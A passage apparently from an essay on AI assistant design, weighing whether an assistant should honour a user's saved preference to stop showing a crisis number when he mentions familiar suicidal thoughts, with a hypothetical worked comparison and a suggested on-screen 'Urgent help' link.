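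Under the rule, the assistant would leave out the number when Sam mentions familiar thoughts and there is no sign of immediate danger. It would ask about support Sam does want, such as calling a sister or a therapist. It would still give the emergency number if Sam described a plan or had taken an overdose, and it would tell Sam about this exception before saving the preference.

This answer depends on how well the assistant recognises emergencies. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of them. If showing the number every time led half the people in Sam's position to stop mentioning their thoughts, the assistant would show it in only half of the emergencies, and the flexible rule would do better. If only one person in 20 stopped mentioning them, the assistant would show it in 95 per cent, and showing it every time would be the better policy.

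A provider that doesn't know these rates should not let a saved preference remove access to urgent help. It can keep a small "Urgent help" link on the screen, outside the conversation, so the assistant doesn't have to repeat the number whenever Sam mentions the thoughts. Clinicians and people who have been in Sam's position should help test whether users still find the link when they need it.
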